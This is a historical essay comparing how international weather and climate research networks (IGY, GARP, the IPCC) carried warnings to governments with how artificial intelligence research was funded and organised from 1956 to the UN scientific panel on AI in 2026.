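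AIP thinks the warning might have come a decade or more later without the IGY's money for the carbon dioxide record. That may overstate the delay, because Keeling's Swedish rivals were close to accurate data. A few years to a decade seems a fair guess.

GARP has a weaker claim to credit, since neither Manabe's early calculations nor Charney's range depended on its large observing experiment. Pearce and Mahony (2023) rightly credit decades of work on atmospheric circulation and on the data and models needed to study it. But national weather services and a few laboratories did most of that work, and would probably have done much of it without GARP.

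Detecting the warming depended far more on the weather network. In June 1988, James Hansen told a congressional hearing that he was 99 per cent certain that the warming of the 1980s was not due to chance. Like Callendar, he relied on weather-station records, but he had fifty more years of them. Stations with records that long were older than the World Weather Watch, and most of the credit for them belongs to the national services that kept them running.

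### Convincing people in other countries

In 1983 American experts disagreed about how worried to be about climate change. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) contrasts two reports from that year. The National Academy of Sciences emphasised the uncertainties and advised waiting, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described consequences that could be catastrophic. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) defends the academy's report as the consensus of its whole committee and in line with the science of the time. Nicolas Nierenberg is the son of William Nierenberg, who chaired the committee. If this defence is right, the two reports may have differed less about the science than about what to do.

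A foreign government could have picked whichever report suited it. The 1985 Villach conference, an international meeting of 89 people, issued a joint statement that was harder to dismiss. The advisory group that followed included the Soviet scientist Georgy Golitsyn and the Egyptian Mohamed Kassas as well as Manabe and Bolin. The strongest argument that the networks made the finding credible is that it no longer came from one country's laboratories.

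But few governments took notice. Most of the experts at Villach came from developed countries, and the advisory group did not have to report even to its sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

Attendance at the IPCC suggests that wider acceptance came later. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial nations, attended the first session in 1988. The number rose to 48 by 1990 and 98 by 1995. Most of these countries had presumably been exchanging weather data through the WMO for years, but that alone had not interested them in climate change. The panel recruited experts from developing countries partly by paying their fares, and in 1989 it spent about $254,000 on 85 trips. Attendance therefore reflects travel money as well as trust, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with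 the idea that the weather network had persuaded most governments by 1988.

The weather services sometimes even made it harder for climate science to reach the rest of government. In many developing countries the IPCC dealt with the meteorological department, and Agrawala reports that these departments often did a poor job of passing its reports on to the ministries of energy, transport or the environment. Brazil and Mexico were suspicious of the panel because so few developing countries had taken part in its early work, and they successfully pressed for the UN General Assembly to take charge of negotiating a treaty.

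### The White House in 1965

American scientists could also go straight to their own government. *Climate Change in Congressional Hearings* (Johnson, 2016) reviewed hearings and policy reports from 1950 to 1980 and found that scientists had warned policymakers about fossil fuels and the climate as early as the 1950s. Industry was already pushing back in the 1960s.

In February 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that his generation had altered the atmosphere on a global scale, through radioactive materials and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. That November his science advisers published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on pollution. Five scientists, led by Roger Revelle and including Charles David Keeling and Joseph Smagorinsky, wrote its section on carbon dioxide. They expected the air to contain about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide by 2000, possibly enough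 to change the climate markedly. They suggested looking into ways of deliberately cooling the Earth, such as scattering reflective particles over the oceans, but did not propose burning less fuel.

Agrawala calls this the first official recognition that human activity could change the climate. It came two years before GARP, so scientists evidently did not need GARP to reach a president. They may still have needed the IGY, because Revelle's group relied on Keeling's measurements.

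The warning was not forgotten straight away. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, a study of what the American government knew before it passed that law, disputes a later Supreme Court statement that the study of climate change was then in its infancy. But this knowledge led to little action. According to Allan (2014), the government supported climate research at the start of the 1970s, mainly in a few national laboratories, but climate was not a political issue.

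In a 1993 study, Hart and Victor followed the leading scientists in two American research programmes, one on the carbon cycle and one on modelling the atmosphere, from the IGY to the aftermath of the UN's 1972 environment conference. These scientists pursued professional autonomy, took up weather modification, and later adopted environmentalism. They changed strategy mainly because of events in politics and policy, not because of their own discoveries. On this account, the networks looked for concerns the government already had more than they brought it concern about the climate.

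Much of GARP's history fits this account, beginning with the 1961 proposal that linked prediction to weather modification. In a related paper, *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy*, Hart adds that the scientists took sides in disputes over which agencies should control weather modification, hoping to gain allies for their research. He judges that none of their strategies was "particularly successful".

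Hart and Victor's account is less helpful for the 1980s, which their study does not cover. At Villach, a new finding about methane and other gases did change what scientists were willing to say.

### Why governments created the IPCC

Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a climate treaty rather than another study. Governments had just signed the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, and he hoped to repeat that success. After Villach he wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. Much of Agrawala's explanation of the IPCC concerns how American officials responded to this letter.

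A board from several agencies discussed it during 1986. The State Department and the EPA liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and the remedies expensive. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials". It also had other reasons to resent the report. Its own assessment had competed with the Villach meetings for the same scientists, and its officials had tried without much success to promote their results there.

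The agencies compromised on an assessment by governments. The energy department got its official experts, the White House got more time, and supporters of a convention could hope that other countries would become interested. The United States then pressed for the plan at the WMO, whose executive council adopted it in June 1987.

That date weakens the argument that outspoken experts pushed governments into creating the panel. The Bellagio workshop, which proposed a limit on the rate of warming, took place five months later, and the Toronto conference a year later. Officials in Washington cannot have been reacting to either meeting, though they may have worried about what independent advisers would say next.

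GARP influenced the panel's design. In 1987 Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist and former director of the World Climate Programme, was working with the American climate office. He had worked with the Intergovernmental Panel on the First GARP Global Experiment in the 1970s, and he proposed an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Assessment of Climate Change" along similar lines. This is Döös's own account, given ten years later, but the similar names support it.

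The WMO's official channel nearly failed at this point. The American representative resisted the idea, and the United States never formally submitted the proposal. The WMO's staff, who had been closely involved in the discussions, went ahead without a formal submission, and in March 1988 the secretary-general sent a slightly altered version to member governments.

Several writers think governments wanted the panel so that they could control the experts. Haas is one of them, so he doubts his own theory in this case. In a passage that Hughes quotes, he argues that the panel was designed "to keep science on a tight leash". *Origin and Design*, a chapter on its founding, also finds that the panel's intergovernmental status gave policymakers a direct channel of influence. Pearce and Mahony mention rival American departments that were keen on government oversight.

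This seems right about the White House and the Department of Energy, but less so about the State Department and the EPA, which wanted to make a treaty easier to reach. Agrawala suggests their disagreement helped protect the panel, because no side could run it and all had to accept an independent scientist as chairman. Agrawala had worked for the IPCC as an analyst and may have been inclined to think well of it. He also admits much of the bargaining remains obscure.

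Agrawala thinks 1985 was the earliest opportunity for governments to create such a panel, because in 1979 there was enough evidence to arouse interest but not serious international concern. By 1979 the WMO was already nearly thirty years old, and GARP had been running for more than a decade. The networks contributed a design, a chairman, and some of the knowledge that the Villach experts had agreed on, but most of the political pressure came from Tolba and from a quarrel inside one government.

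### Why ozone went faster

The best available comparison is with ozone. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the layer of ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write the rules. The IGY also played a part, because the British scientists who reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 used measurements from Halley Bay, a base Britain had set up for the IGY.

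| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| First convention | 1985 | 1992 |
| Agreement on binding limits | 1987 | 1997 |
| Scientific assessments before the convention | Informal, with little government involvement | Approved by governments |
| Governments pressing for a convention in 1985 | An influential coalition | No such coalition |
| What limits would affect | A group of chemicals | Energy and land use throughout the economy |

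Agrawala judged that when governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, the evidence on climate was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone. If so, stronger evidence cannot explain why the ozone treaty came first. A better network cannot explain it either, because climate scientists had the larger one.

Industry made a great difference. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) describes how leading chemical firms such as DuPont and ICI first opposed binding rules and then supported them. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs, manufacturers raced to sell substitutes. Oil and coal companies had no comparable substitute for fossil fuels, and American ones lobbied hard against any binding agreement. Karen Litfin, whose study of the ozone negotiations Hughes summarises, gives scientists a smaller role than Haas does. In her account, scientists first defined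 the problem, but many were reluctant to discuss policy, and intermediaries who interpreted their findings for policymakers did more to shape the debate.

The success over ozone may even have made an agreement on climate harder to reach. Tolba had alienated some of America's allies during the ozone negotiations, and American officials did not want him to have as much control again. Two cases are too few to prove much, particularly when they affected each other, but they suggest that once the experts had agreed, the costs and the number of willing governments mattered far more than how well scientists had organised themselves.

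### Did relying on science slow governments down?

The historian Joshua Howe thinks the networks may have done some harm. In *Behind the Curve* (2014), he argues that scientists and their allies relied too much on knowledge to force political change. They concentrated on doing more research and reaching a consensus, and gave less attention to conflicts over money and values. Opponents could then resist action by disputing the science or asking for more of it.

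GARP's scientists certainly had this habit. Despite its warnings, the Stockholm study of 1971 mainly recommended more research. The participants stood to gain from this because they worked in the institutions that would do the research. The White House's position in 1986 is even better evidence, because an assessment gave the White House a respectable reason to wait.

It is harder to show that a different approach would have worked sooner. In 1985 the evidence could have supported a basic convention, but too few governments wanted one, and campaigning scientists would have had to persuade many more. The assessments may have helped persuade them. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have agreed on the 1992 convention without the IPCC. He said it had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate.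 Agrawala treats him as a disinterested witness, although Ripert had chaired one of the IPCC's committees.

Howe's argument is more convincing for the years after 1992, when governments had both a treaty and regular reports on the science. Hughes points out that by 2024 the IPCC had completed six rounds of assessments and emissions were still rising. A shortage of scientific information could hardly have been the reason.

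## How artificial intelligence research was organised, 1956–2010

Governments also paid for most artificial intelligence research, but each funded work in its own country and wanted something particular from it. The field took its name from a request for a private grant, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months of the summer of 1956 studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire. They assumed that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The Rockefeller Foundation's officers had doubts but gave $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The National Science Foundation received nearly 6,000 times as much for the IGY in the same few years.

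The military was already funding research by another route. The US Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, paid for the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used to prove theorems in logic. The next year John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a verbal agreement. The director of a military-funded laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch.

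That director was Jerome Wiesner, who by 1961 was President Kennedy's science adviser and wanted him to propose the meteorologists' plan to Khrushchev. So the founders of artificial intelligence knew one of the people who mattered most to GARP's beginnings, but they had nothing to ask of the Soviet Union.

### One patron in Washington

In 1962 the Defense Department's research agency, now DARPA, opened an office for information processing, which soon became the field's main funder. The office's first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, justified artificial intelligence as a key to better command and control, which means gathering reports and issuing orders in war, but he gave researchers a lot of freedom. Project MAC, an MIT project that let many people use one computer at once, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on artificial intelligence, with few specific objectives.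 DARPA gave most of its support to MIT, Carnegie Tech and Stanford, and later the Stanford Research Institute.

The head of one of these artificial intelligence laboratories had to satisfy a single office in Washington, whereas a meteorologist who wanted upper-air data had to deal with the weather services of dozens of countries. This was convenient, but it made the field vulnerable to changes in the office's priorities. In 1969 Congress restricted the Defense Department's basic research to work with a direct military use, and DARPA began to ask for more reports and more tangible results.

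### What governments asked their advisers

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was also wondering what it was paying for. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973) began with the council's problem, a growing number of grant applications. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on the motion of fluids, described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to people in the field. He finished it in July 1972, and the council published it the following year with other scientists' comments.

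Lighthill thought well of factory automation and of computers as an aid to psychology and neurology. He criticised the research between these two areas much more harshly, especially the work on robots, and credited the field's successes to older disciplines. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. McCarthy was hardly neutral, since he ran a laboratory that did such work, but readers need to know which results a critic has in mind.

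The council was not neutral either. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. The report is therefore better evidence of what British science administrators wanted in 1972 than of what machines could eventually do.

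The Lighthill report also had effects in the United States. The Defense Department set up a panel, including some leading artificial intelligence researchers, to assess DARPA's programme. The panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a definite military purpose.

Officials in both countries did receive expert advice about artificial intelligence, but they had asked whether the research was worth the money. The UN conference of 1972 had recommended that GARP find out whether people were changing the climate. Nobody asked Lighthill or the American panel to find out what machines might do if the research succeeded.

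### The race of the 1980s

Officials gave more money when they thought another country might beat theirs. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project to build a computer that would use rules of logic to draw conclusions from stored facts, rather than mainly do arithmetic. It would have many processors working at the same time. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the investment as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over ten years. The project employed around 100 young engineers.

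The American reply was openly military. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) described a radar that was supposed to track enemy aircraft automatically. The enemy, which had the same radar, sent in planes in groups of four that split up in different directions as they came over the horizon. The computer kept aiming the radar at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but programmers had to write it at home and fly it out to the radar sites, which took several days. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot.

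It planned three of them: a self-driving vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots, and a system to help run a naval battle. The plan put the cost at about $600 million for the first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984. It recorded that commanders were worried about autonomous systems during the shift from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire might change quickly. The planners presented this concern as part of the case for better computers.

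Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. They list Japan's programme as one of several motives, along with the Reagan administration's military build-up and the Falklands War, which had shown what "smart" weapons could do. DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew its support, partly because it feared that its enemies would use an unfavourable book. They conclude that the programme had remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised.

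Total federal funding for artificial intelligence rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the Defense Department provided over 90 per cent of the money for applied research. When the results disappointed, the emphasis in high-performance computing moved to other "grand challenges". The National Research Council gives weather modelling as an example.

Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme of 1983–87, in which government and industry together spent about £350 million on advanced computing. The European Community responded with ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology. The Community's Council of national ministers adopted it on 28 February 1984 on the initiative of Commissioner Étienne Davignon, according to CVCE's *Council Decision on the ESPRIT Programme (28 February 1984)* (1984).

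### Two partial exceptions

ESPRIT came closest to an intergovernmental programme like GARP, because member states had agreed to it and financed it together. Its central funding was far larger. GARP's central fund received only about $150,000 from the WMO and ICSU in 1974, while The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work* reported that ESPRIT's second phase had a budget of $2 billion over five years and would benefit some 500 companies. That money had been in doubt for a year because the British government opposed it.

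ESPRIT's purpose was quite different from GARP's. It aimed to provide European industry with the technology it needed to compete in the 1990s, according to *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Artificial intelligence was only one part of the programme, alongside subjects such as microelectronics. In March 1984 Kenneth Baker, Britain's minister for information technology, asked the House of Commons to support ESPRIT as a way to strengthen the industry's "technological competitiveness" (Hansard, 1984). While GARP needed the Soviet Union and the United States to work together, ESPRIT's governments joined forces largely because they feared falling behind the United States and Japan, neither of which was a member.

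Like the WMO, the programme aimed at internationally accepted standards. It also had an official route to ministers. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 11 April 1988* (1988), which set up the second phase, cites a proposal from the Commission, cooperation with the European Parliament and an opinion from the Economic and Social Committee. By 1984 at least one intergovernmental body was paying for research on computing and could in principle have considered a warning about machines, but its members wanted it to look after an industry.

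The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project presented their ideas at an international symposium before it started, and ICOT, the institute that ran it, received individual foreign scientists. The American computer scientist Evan Tick came in February 1987, then returned that September for a year on the first grant of an exchange between ICOT and the US National Science Foundation. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) claims an "insider's view" of the project. The organisers also let foreigners judge the results. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992), a professor at Darmstadt in Germany, praised the gains from parallel processing and the use of logic as a common basis for machines and software.

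However, these visitors were guests on what ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes as a Japanese national project, and no other government had a vote on it. A foreign scientist could learn its methods and take them home but could not commit a laboratory in Darmstadt to part of the plan, whereas a national government could commit a ship to GARP.

### Tbilisi, 1975

Researchers had been meeting across borders since 1969, when the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence took place in Washington. The conference was then held every two years, first in London, then at Stanford, and in September 1975 in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia. Several hundred people attended each time, about half of them Americans. McCarthy (1975), in *Participation of a Would-Be Emigrant in a Scientific Conference*, described the organising committee as individuals "representing only themselves".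 The committee had no official connection even with the American professional group to which most researchers belonged.

At Stanford in 1973, a delegation from the Soviet Council of Cybernetics invited the committee to hold its next meeting in the Soviet Union. The members were sceptical, but the delegation accepted all their terms, including that an American would have complete authority over the programme. Eight members voted for the Soviet Union, three for Japan and one for West Germany.

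A dispute followed over Alexander Lerner, a prominent Soviet specialist in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He had lost his job in 1971 after trying to emigrate. The American Jack Minker organised a panel and invited Lerner to speak. Three Soviet scientists came to MIT in April 1975 to discuss the programme and were surprised to find a panel run by Minker, who had wanted to move the whole meeting elsewhere. McCarthy agreed to take Minker's place. In May the New York Times reported that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told Lerner he could not attend.

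All but one of the foreign organisers then signed a letter threatening a public protest. The Soviet side mainly argued that institutions had nominated the members of its delegation, and none had nominated Lerner. The foreigners answered that people came to the conference as individuals, not as delegates. On the opening morning the Georgian host proposed that Lerner take part as a guest, outside the delegation, if he and the foreign organisers promised to discourage political activity. They agreed, and the panel went ahead normally. *AI & State Security, Sept ’75* (1975), published in the Soviet dissidents' underground bulletin, the Chronicle of Current Events, reported that the international committee had included four scientists in Lerner's position among the participants. Two brothers from Tbilisi who had also lost their jobs attended his panel, and the KGB afterwards made them promise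 to stay away unless they were properly invited.

McCarthy was involved in all this, but he acknowledges that there were things he did not know, including who made the final Soviet decision. He had heard that the Presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences discussed the matter. The science counsellor at the American embassy also wanted to be kept informed. Officials on both sides were thus paying attention to who might attend the conference. The researchers exchanged technical work. IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1975) opens with papers on mathematical proofs and theories of learning. The committee had no parent organisation to which it could have sent any finding.

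The principle the Western organisers defended was a good one and helped Lerner, but it also meant that they could not speak for their governments. The scientists at Villach in 1985 also attended as individuals, but the WMO and UNEP had invited them and could pass their conclusions on to governments. Soviet AI researchers later got an official body. According to *Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), the Academy of Sciences established a Council on Artificial Intelligence in 1987 after a scientist named Pospelov argued for one, complaining that the country lagged behind the capitalist states. The council was another national institution, and its founders justified it by pointing to competition between countries.

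### Why a program did not need other countries

Weather that moves at 10 metres a second covers about 4,300 km in five days, more than the distance from Lisbon to Moscow. A Soviet forecaster therefore needed readings from countries on the other side of the Cold War to predict the weather five days ahead. Those readings had to be taken at the time, because the wind can't be measured afterwards.

Newell and Simon could test the Logic Theorist in California without coordinating with researchers abroad. They used theorems from a well-known treatise by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, which any rival could find in a library. To check the result, a critic elsewhere needed a computer and a description of the method. Some programs did need foreign material, such as Russian text for a translating machine, but a laboratory could buy the text, or record speakers once, and use the same data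 for years.

Cost can also force countries to cooperate. European states founded the physics laboratory CERN by treaty in the 1950s because a large particle accelerator was too expensive for most of them. Computers were expensive too, but one American agency could easily afford Project MAC's $2.3 million a year. Smaller countries might have gained from sharing time on a large machine, but the United States, which led the field, could manage without them.

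Researchers still had things worth pooling, but in speech recognition they did not agree on a test. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the office, wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended 1,000 words, on a restricted subject, from a few people in a quiet room. HARPY, a program from Carnegie, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the details of the tests beforehand. Some of DARPA's own managers concluded that the effort had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years.

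When DARPA resumed speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. The agency and the National Bureau of Standards then ran annual evaluations in which participants were tested on the same material. Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI also took part. Participants could see which methods worked best and quickly adopted them, although critics thought this narrowed the range of ideas. In 1974 GARP's committee had been unsure about holding a "competition" between modellers. DARPA's evaluations were very like such a competition, and they included foreign entrants without requiring a treaty. In 2010 American university researchers began an annual object-recognition contest using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web.

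The field's closest equivalent to Keeling's carbon dioxide record was a series of scores on a common test, repeated every year. Like Keeling's record, the scores depended more on American agencies than on any international body. They measured only how well programs transcribed speech, so a minister could not have learned from them how fast machines in general were improving.

| Programme | Sponsor | Shared object of study | Permanent data system | Government members | Advisory route |
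|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | WMO and ICSU | The atmosphere | World Weather Watch | Yes, through the WMO | Committee of scientists to the WMO and its member states |
| DARPA's programmes | US Defense Department | None | None, but annual speech tests from the 1980s | United States only | Panels advising the department |
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government and companies | A prototype computer | None | Japan only | Evaluators reporting on the project |
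| ESPRIT | European Community | None | None, but work on common standards | Community members | Commission to the Council of ministers |
| Joint conferences | An informal committee | None | None, but published proceedings | None | None |

In the 1990s companies took over more of the field. The number of American patents related to artificial intelligence rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, with IBM and Hitachi the largest holders. DARPA's budget for basic research in information sciences fell from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996. Much of the technology went into larger products, from cars to office software, where customers hardly noticed it. Firms that sold such products had good reason to keep their best methods secret. Weather services had more reason to share, because one that withheld its morning readings would have made its neighbours' forecasts worse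 and risked losing the data it needed from them.

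## Does the missing programme explain why machine warnings did not reach governments?

Artificial intelligence never had a programme like GARP, and for decades no government accepted responsibility for finding out how dangerous intelligent machines might become. It is tempting to treat the missing programme as the cause, but the two facts may have little to do with each other. The hypothesis needs five premises:

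1. Researchers were worried about intelligent machines and wanted governments to know.
2. Concern about the climate reached governments through the data, models, people and official channels that the IGY, GARP and the weather services had built up.
3. Artificial intelligence had no such network.
4. A warning about a technical danger cannot reach governments without one.
5. With such a network, the warning about machines would have reached governments much earlier.

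The premise about climate is only partly true. The networks did more to produce the evidence than to make governments act on it, and scientists had reached President Johnson in 1965 without GARP. The premise that artificial intelligence had no network is closer to the truth, although ESPRIT was accountable to ministers.

The nearest equivalent of the IPCC for artificial intelligence is a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

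### Michie's meeting and his poll

In June 1972 the Rockefeller Foundation hosted ten men for five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, had proposed the meeting. The papers he chose for it included one by his wartime friend I. J. Good on the first ultraintelligent machine. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructs the discussion from archives. The participants listed several dangers, including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, help for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat competition between countries. They also discussed having the state monitor access to large databases, but the conclusion they signed was that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

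Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. He later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field, and published some of the answers in *Nature*. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports that about half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

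Nearly half of those who answered saw a serious risk, which suggests that the field did have concerns to pass on. The poll is weak evidence, though. Michie did not explain how he chose the 67 or how many of them answered this question. He reported no answer between "negligible" and "substantial", so a scientist who thought the risk small but worth watching may have had no good option. Most respondents also expected intelligent machines to enrich human culture rather than weaken it.

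Few of Michie's colleagues wanted to do anything about the risk, whatever they told him. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, though Lord Balfour of Burleigh had advised him not to. Balfour, a Bank of Scotland director who had attended the meeting as a layman, had noticed little support for the idea. Michie then tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold a second conference, on the Greek island of Spetsai, but each time he could not find enough money or participants.

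Powell thinks the researchers were disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to judge the effects on society. In her view they feared for their funding, and some expected future machines to solve the problems. Her evidence is good for Michie, who knew that Lighthill's report would soon cost him money and broadened the agenda from threats alone to threats and benefits. She says more research is needed to separate the motives of the others.

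The group had ties to governments. Robert Taylor had spent five years at DARPA, and Takayasu Ito had worked with the Japanese ministry that later ran the Fifth Generation project. Michie invited Shirley Williams, a member of the British cabinet from 1974, to the conference planned for Spetsai. The conference never took place, but a missing network cannot explain why, because Michie knew people in government and could not interest enough people in his own field.

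### The 2008–09 panel

A generation later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chairman, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nearly all were prominent researchers. They corresponded for several months and met at Asilomar, in California, in February 2009.

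One of the panel's three subgroups considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The members still wanted research on ways to verify how complex programs would behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The subgroup also proposed telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were. If the panel had been able to advise ministers directly in 2009, it would therefore mainly have reassured them.

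The other subgroups were more worried about immediate dangers. They discussed how criminals and hostile governments might use machine learning in malicious software, and who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake.

Selman later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, that the warnings had come from outside the field and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years later, by his account, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computer vision was finally starting to work. He based this on colleagues he knew rather than a survey, but he had co-chaired the sceptical panel and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its complacency.

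The panel was also small, and its president had picked its members. Even so, it casts doubt on the premise that researchers were worried in the years just before 2010. That premise fits the early 1970s better, but only as a description of how researchers would answer a survey. Although the climate scientists at Stockholm in 1971 also disagreed among themselves, they asked for an international monitoring programme. No comparable group of computer scientists asked for anything similar.

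### Molecular biologists, 1974–76

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some of the biologists feared that bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. It had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American sponsor of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH issued safety rules for the research it funded in June 1976, and Britain created an advisory group on genetic manipulation that year.

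The biologists' public appeal led to official rules in two years, without a worldwide observing system or an intergovernmental research programme. A warning can therefore reach governments without a network like the one in climate science. But few governments were involved, and they lost little by postponing some experiments, so the case does not show that the same route would have worked for fossil fuels.

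Counting Berg's committee and the NIH as a network would not save the premise, because American artificial intelligence would then have had one too. The National Academy of Sciences had appointed the committee, and the NIH could attach conditions to its grants. DARPA was the main sponsor of American artificial intelligence and could also have attached conditions, but nobody seems to have asked it to.

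The 2009 report suggests why. In it, Horvitz and Selman wrote that biologists had to respond quickly to a new ability to alter genes, whereas progress in artificial intelligence had been gradual and even the field's own scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. In 1974 Berg could name the experiments that worried him, which a laboratory could have carried out that summer, but no computer scientist could have named a program that colleagues should not write.

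### How the warnings arrived after 2023

Artificial intelligence has since become a counterexample itself. In May 2023 the heads of several leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Security Council first met on the risks of AI that year, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, and China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse". In November Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing, Good and Michie had broken codes. Governments there agreed to support a scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second full edition, the International AI Safety Report 2026, appeared in February 2026.

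The General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) calls the panel the first global scientific body on the subject. The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair it. In July 2026 the panel took its findings to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting in Geneva open to all UN members. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

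The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, as the scientists at Villach had, but governments can respond at a separate meeting. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). The IPCC had by then been at work for nearly four decades, so climate scientists may have helped indirectly by showing the UN what such a panel could do.

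If Selman's date is right, the General Assembly's decision came about eleven years after the mood among researchers changed. Climate scientists took seventeen years to get from the Stockholm study of 1971 to the IPCC, even though GARP was running for most of that time. The comparison is rough, because both starting dates are debatable and because by 2023 ministers could try the machines themselves in a web browser. But the dates give little sign that the lack of a programme caused any delay once researchers had become worried.

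The companies had a route to ministers that no climate scientist had. In the summer of 2026 the G7 countries invited AI executives to the leaders' table at Évian, France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). On 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the Security Council. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and both called for international cooperation.

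The company chiefs who gave the warning were also selling the product. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio told the same meeting not to believe companies that claimed to be trapped in a race, because their own choices had created it. A minister who doubted a climate scientist in 1988 could ask the national weather service, but many countries have no comparable office to ask about a new AI model. The day before the briefing, the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries called for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), they also wanted every region to have access to the expertise and trusted evaluation it needs to judge the technology. The lack of a network may therefore hinder governments more in checking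 a warning than in hearing it.

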